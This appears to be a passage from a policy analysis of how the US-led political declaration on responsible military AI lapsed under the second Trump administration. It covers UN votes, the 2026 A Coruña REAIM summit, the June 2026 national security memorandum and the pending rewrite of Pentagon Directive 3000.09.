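The second plenary was due in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and apparently never took place. That alone does not show what became of the American commitment. The United States could have formally withdrawn its endorsement, which would have required only a public notice, or officials could have disowned the text without withdrawing. They could also have let the meetings lapse while the endorsement stood, and the US military could have kept following the measures even without meetings.

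There is no evidence that the United States has withdrawn from the Declaration or disavowed it. Strong but indirect evidence suggests that the Declaration's process lapsed. US policy still contains much of what the Declaration's measures ask for, though the Pentagon is under orders to rewrite its main rule on autonomous weapons.

### From praise to silence

The Trump administration's first known statement on the Declaration was favorable. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the United States presented the Declaration as the basis of a forum it had created "in the spirit of collaboration," and called the ten measures "foundational." The submission gives a total of 58 endorsing states "as of March 2025," so officials completed it in March or later, after Trump took office in January. The submission is the best evidence that the administration did not disavow the Declaration early on. It is weaker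 evidence that the process was still running, because it gives no date for a second plenary and no results from the working groups.

By the autumn, US diplomats had stopped mentioning the Declaration in their main UN statements on military AI. The US *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for 27 October, rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI" but offered to "engage with countries to foster innovation." On 6 November the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States voted no after supporting a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

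The United States' *Explanation of vote* gave the delegation's reasons and recalled that the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It did not mention the Declaration, which drew on both and would have been an obvious third item. A short statement has to leave out a lot, so the omission was not a disavowal, but it does suggest that the Declaration no longer mattered much to the people drafting US positions.

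The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing it. The same five states and Belarus opposed Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States had also supported that resolution's predecessor. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin list the change of administration among the likely reasons for the US shift.

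In committee, the United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. According to Klare, the resolution called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed nearly the same rule in the February 2023 text of the Declaration.

The votes show a turn against UN work on military AI, but they are poor evidence about support for the Declaration, because its endorsers have taken different positions on that work. Israel endorsed the Declaration but voted against both December resolutions, while Austria, the Netherlands and South Korea endorsed it and also sponsored UN resolutions.

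### A halt that nobody announced

The claim that the process ended comes from outside the government. In February 2026, Just Security wrote that it "stopped" with the change of administration. In July, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) said the United States had "suspended its efforts," which would leave room for them to resume. Neither article cites an official announcement, and none has surfaced elsewhere.

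The inference is still reasonable, because the plenary was the center of the process and there is no record of one after 2024. But the absence of a record does not establish who ended the process, when it ended, or whether anyone decided to end it, and it does not rule out private contacts between officials.

A contrary report that US officials reaffirmed the Declaration in February 2026 has even less evidence to support it. No statement, transcript or named official has turned up to confirm it.

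### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 initially endorsed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsements by 26 February. It was the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China endorsed. The United States attended, but Horowitz and Kahn noted that its delegation was substantially smaller than the one it sent to Seoul.

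No government officially explained its choice. Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) linked the missing endorsements to the document's more specific recommendations.

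That second explanation fits the United States poorly. The REAIM document calls for legal reviews, training in what systems can and cannot do, testing for defined uses, and audit trails, nearly all of which the United States had asked other countries to accept in the Declaration. A likelier obstacle is that the document takes note of the UN resolution on military AI, which the United States had voted against two months earlier.

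The administration was colder toward the UN itself. Early in 2026 it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, and the Commission then met only informally. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the administration also stayed away from the UN's first meeting on military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Russia had voted against that meeting too, but it attended and submitted a paper.

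### The administration's case

The administration's argument begins with sovereignty, since a government answers to its own citizens and soldiers for how it fights. In the General Assembly, however, a majority made up largely of states without advanced military AI can adopt texts over the objections of the few that build and use it. The American warning about "centralized control" was about where the 2025 resolution might lead, and it had a point. The resolution itself only arranged a three-day exchange of views, but the Secretary-General had already recommended a dedicated UN process, and by June 2026 most states at the Geneva meeting wanted one, according to Just Security.

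The administration also argues that new rules could do harm. In its 2025 submission, the United States reasoned that:

1. A weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, so novelty alone does not make it illegal.
2. The rules on attacks already apply whatever technology a military uses.
3. A vague new standard, such as "meaningful human control," could therefore add little protection while prohibiting systems that militaries have used for decades.
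4. Some of those systems spare civilians. Homing munitions, for example, can hit a target with fewer shots and smaller warheads.

The argument depends mainly on its third step. Supporters of a treaty would reply that negotiators can define the standard and exempt familiar defensive systems. The argument is strong against an undefined rule but much weaker against a carefully drafted one. Because the Declaration bans nothing, the argument does not apply to it.

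Officials describe US practice as the "gold standard." The United States makes many of its policies public, so other militaries can copy them without a new institution or a long negotiation. This holds as long as the policies are good and remain in place. But a small defense ministry may need help turning an American directive into a working test program, and the Declaration's meetings were meant to provide that help.

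None of this explains why the process stopped. The administration said in its explanation of vote that it welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN," which the Declaration offered. The United States had written the Declaration, only governments took part in its meetings, and it was not legally binding. An administration that wanted other countries to follow American practice had good reason to continue the process.

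The administration has still reached at least one international understanding on military AI. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

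### Other explanations for the halt

The State Department's reorganization may have left the Declaration without an office responsible for it. In July 2025 the department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and assigned threats from AI to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. DiNanno's Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), described that bureau's work on AI as promoting American AI security and imposing costs on adversaries who misuse AI. Helping other militaries write testing policies does not fit easily into either task.

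The reorganization may have interrupted work on the Declaration, but it did not require the department to abandon it. The merged arms control bureau is still responsible for reducing "unintentional escalation," which Kahn saw as the Declaration's purpose. The department has also had a year and a half since the reorganization, which is enough time to assign staff to an annual meeting.

Another possibility is that officials dropped the process because it was a Biden project. Three days after taking office, Trump ordered officials to end Biden-era measures regulating advanced AI models, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That order could have discouraged officials from spending effort on the Declaration. But officials still praised the Declaration at the UN a few months later, so the order did not stop them from supporting it publicly.

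The best explanation is that the administration gave the declaration low priority. Just Security points out that the administration's National Defense Strategy calls the "rules-based international order" a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and concludes that the administration has no interest in building norms or helping others to apply them. The agreement with Xi is some evidence against a lack of interest in building norms, but it doesn't show any interest in helping others to apply them. A summit with China's leader brings immediate attention, while training workshops for dozens of smaller militaries take staff time and any benefit arrives years later. The number of endorsing states had also nearly stopped growing before Trump took office, so officials could let the process lapse without much protest. This evidence is circumstantial, and no official has given a reason.

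### What the US military still requires

The United States could neglect the meetings and still follow the measures, but its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is the most discouraging evidence on whether it will. Just Security reports that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism," and limits the constraints on AI to "any lawful use." If that phrase were the whole policy, it would cover measure B, on lawful use, and little else, because most of the other measures call for care, testing and training that the law does not specify.

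The phrase may have a narrower purpose, though. On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on what AI vendors must accept about the military's use of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon can still test a system before using it even if suppliers cannot veto lawful uses. In the dispute that followed over who sets the limits, the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep its Claude models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth insisted that only the Pentagon could decide.

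The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is more reassuring. Several of its requirements closely match the Declaration's measures, although it does not name the Declaration and it rescinds an earlier national security memorandum on AI.

| Measure | Closest provision in the June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|
| B: lawful use | AI must operate in line with applicable law and policy |
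| C: senior oversight | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
| D: unintended bias | Bans embedding "ideological bias," a different problem |
| F: auditability | No explicit requirement for auditable methods and data |
| G: training | A curriculum covering AI's capabilities and limitations |
| H: defined uses | Systems should be "optimized for their intended use" |
| I: testing | Standard testing methods, due within 120 days |
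| J: safeguards | Staff can monitor a system and take corrective action |

The memorandum's ban on ideological bias would not cover a target-recognition system that mistakes farm trucks for military ones, although its testing requirements might. On testing, Klare sees the memorandum as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance and part of a more cautious turn. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also leaves responsibility for AI within the military chain of command and gives no role to outside regulators. The Declaration took the same approach.

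The biggest uncertainty is the future of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy behind measure C. The memorandum's deadline for updating it fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The 2023 version, which requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, presumably still applies.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The order does not require any of these changes, but they would conflict with measures C and I, and outsiders might struggle to detect them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department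 has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

Meanwhile the military is using more of this technology. US forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, according to Klare. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Neither development breaches the Declaration, which encourages states to use military AI carefully rather than avoid it. But both make it more important to know whether the testing and approvals happen as written.

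### Whether other states carried on

Every endorsing state had committed to keep talking, so the halt is partly the responsibility of the five governments besides the United States that had taken leading roles in the working groups. Any of them could have invited the other states to meet, but none is known to have done so. Germany's promise in 2025 to keep working on implementation is the last clear public sign of intent.

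Several endorsing states were active on military AI in other forums. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions on the subject, and Spain hosted the A Coruña summit. This suggests that the process suffered more from losing its organizer than from governments losing interest.

Horowitz and Kahn proposed in February 2026 that REAIM take over the practical help with implementation that the Declaration had offered. REAIM is well suited to this role, partly because middle powers have run it from the start, so it can continue despite American indifference. *Pathways to Action* already calls for regional centers of excellence, directories of contacts, and exchanges of methods for legal review. Kenya has since announced that it will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027, which could bring in countries the Declaration mostly failed to reach.

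REAIM is a series of summits, but capacity-building needs people who keep working between them. The expert commission attached to REAIM had recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts, but RSIS found neither in *Pathways to Action*. REAIM also includes companies, academics and campaigners, so the hosts would need closed sessions if they wanted officials to speak frankly. The proposal could work if a few states paid for a small permanent staff, though there is no sign yet that any has offered to.

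The UN talks on autonomous weapons have run separately from the Declaration. Since 2024 the UN's expert group has been refining a draft with a section on prohibitions, a subject the Declaration avoids. The group's task was to agree on the elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. According to Just Security, the group's mandate ran to the end of 2026, and a review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November was to decide its future. Palayer and Bruun report that in the 2025 sessions the United States argued that human control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with the law of war, but that existing law does not require them.
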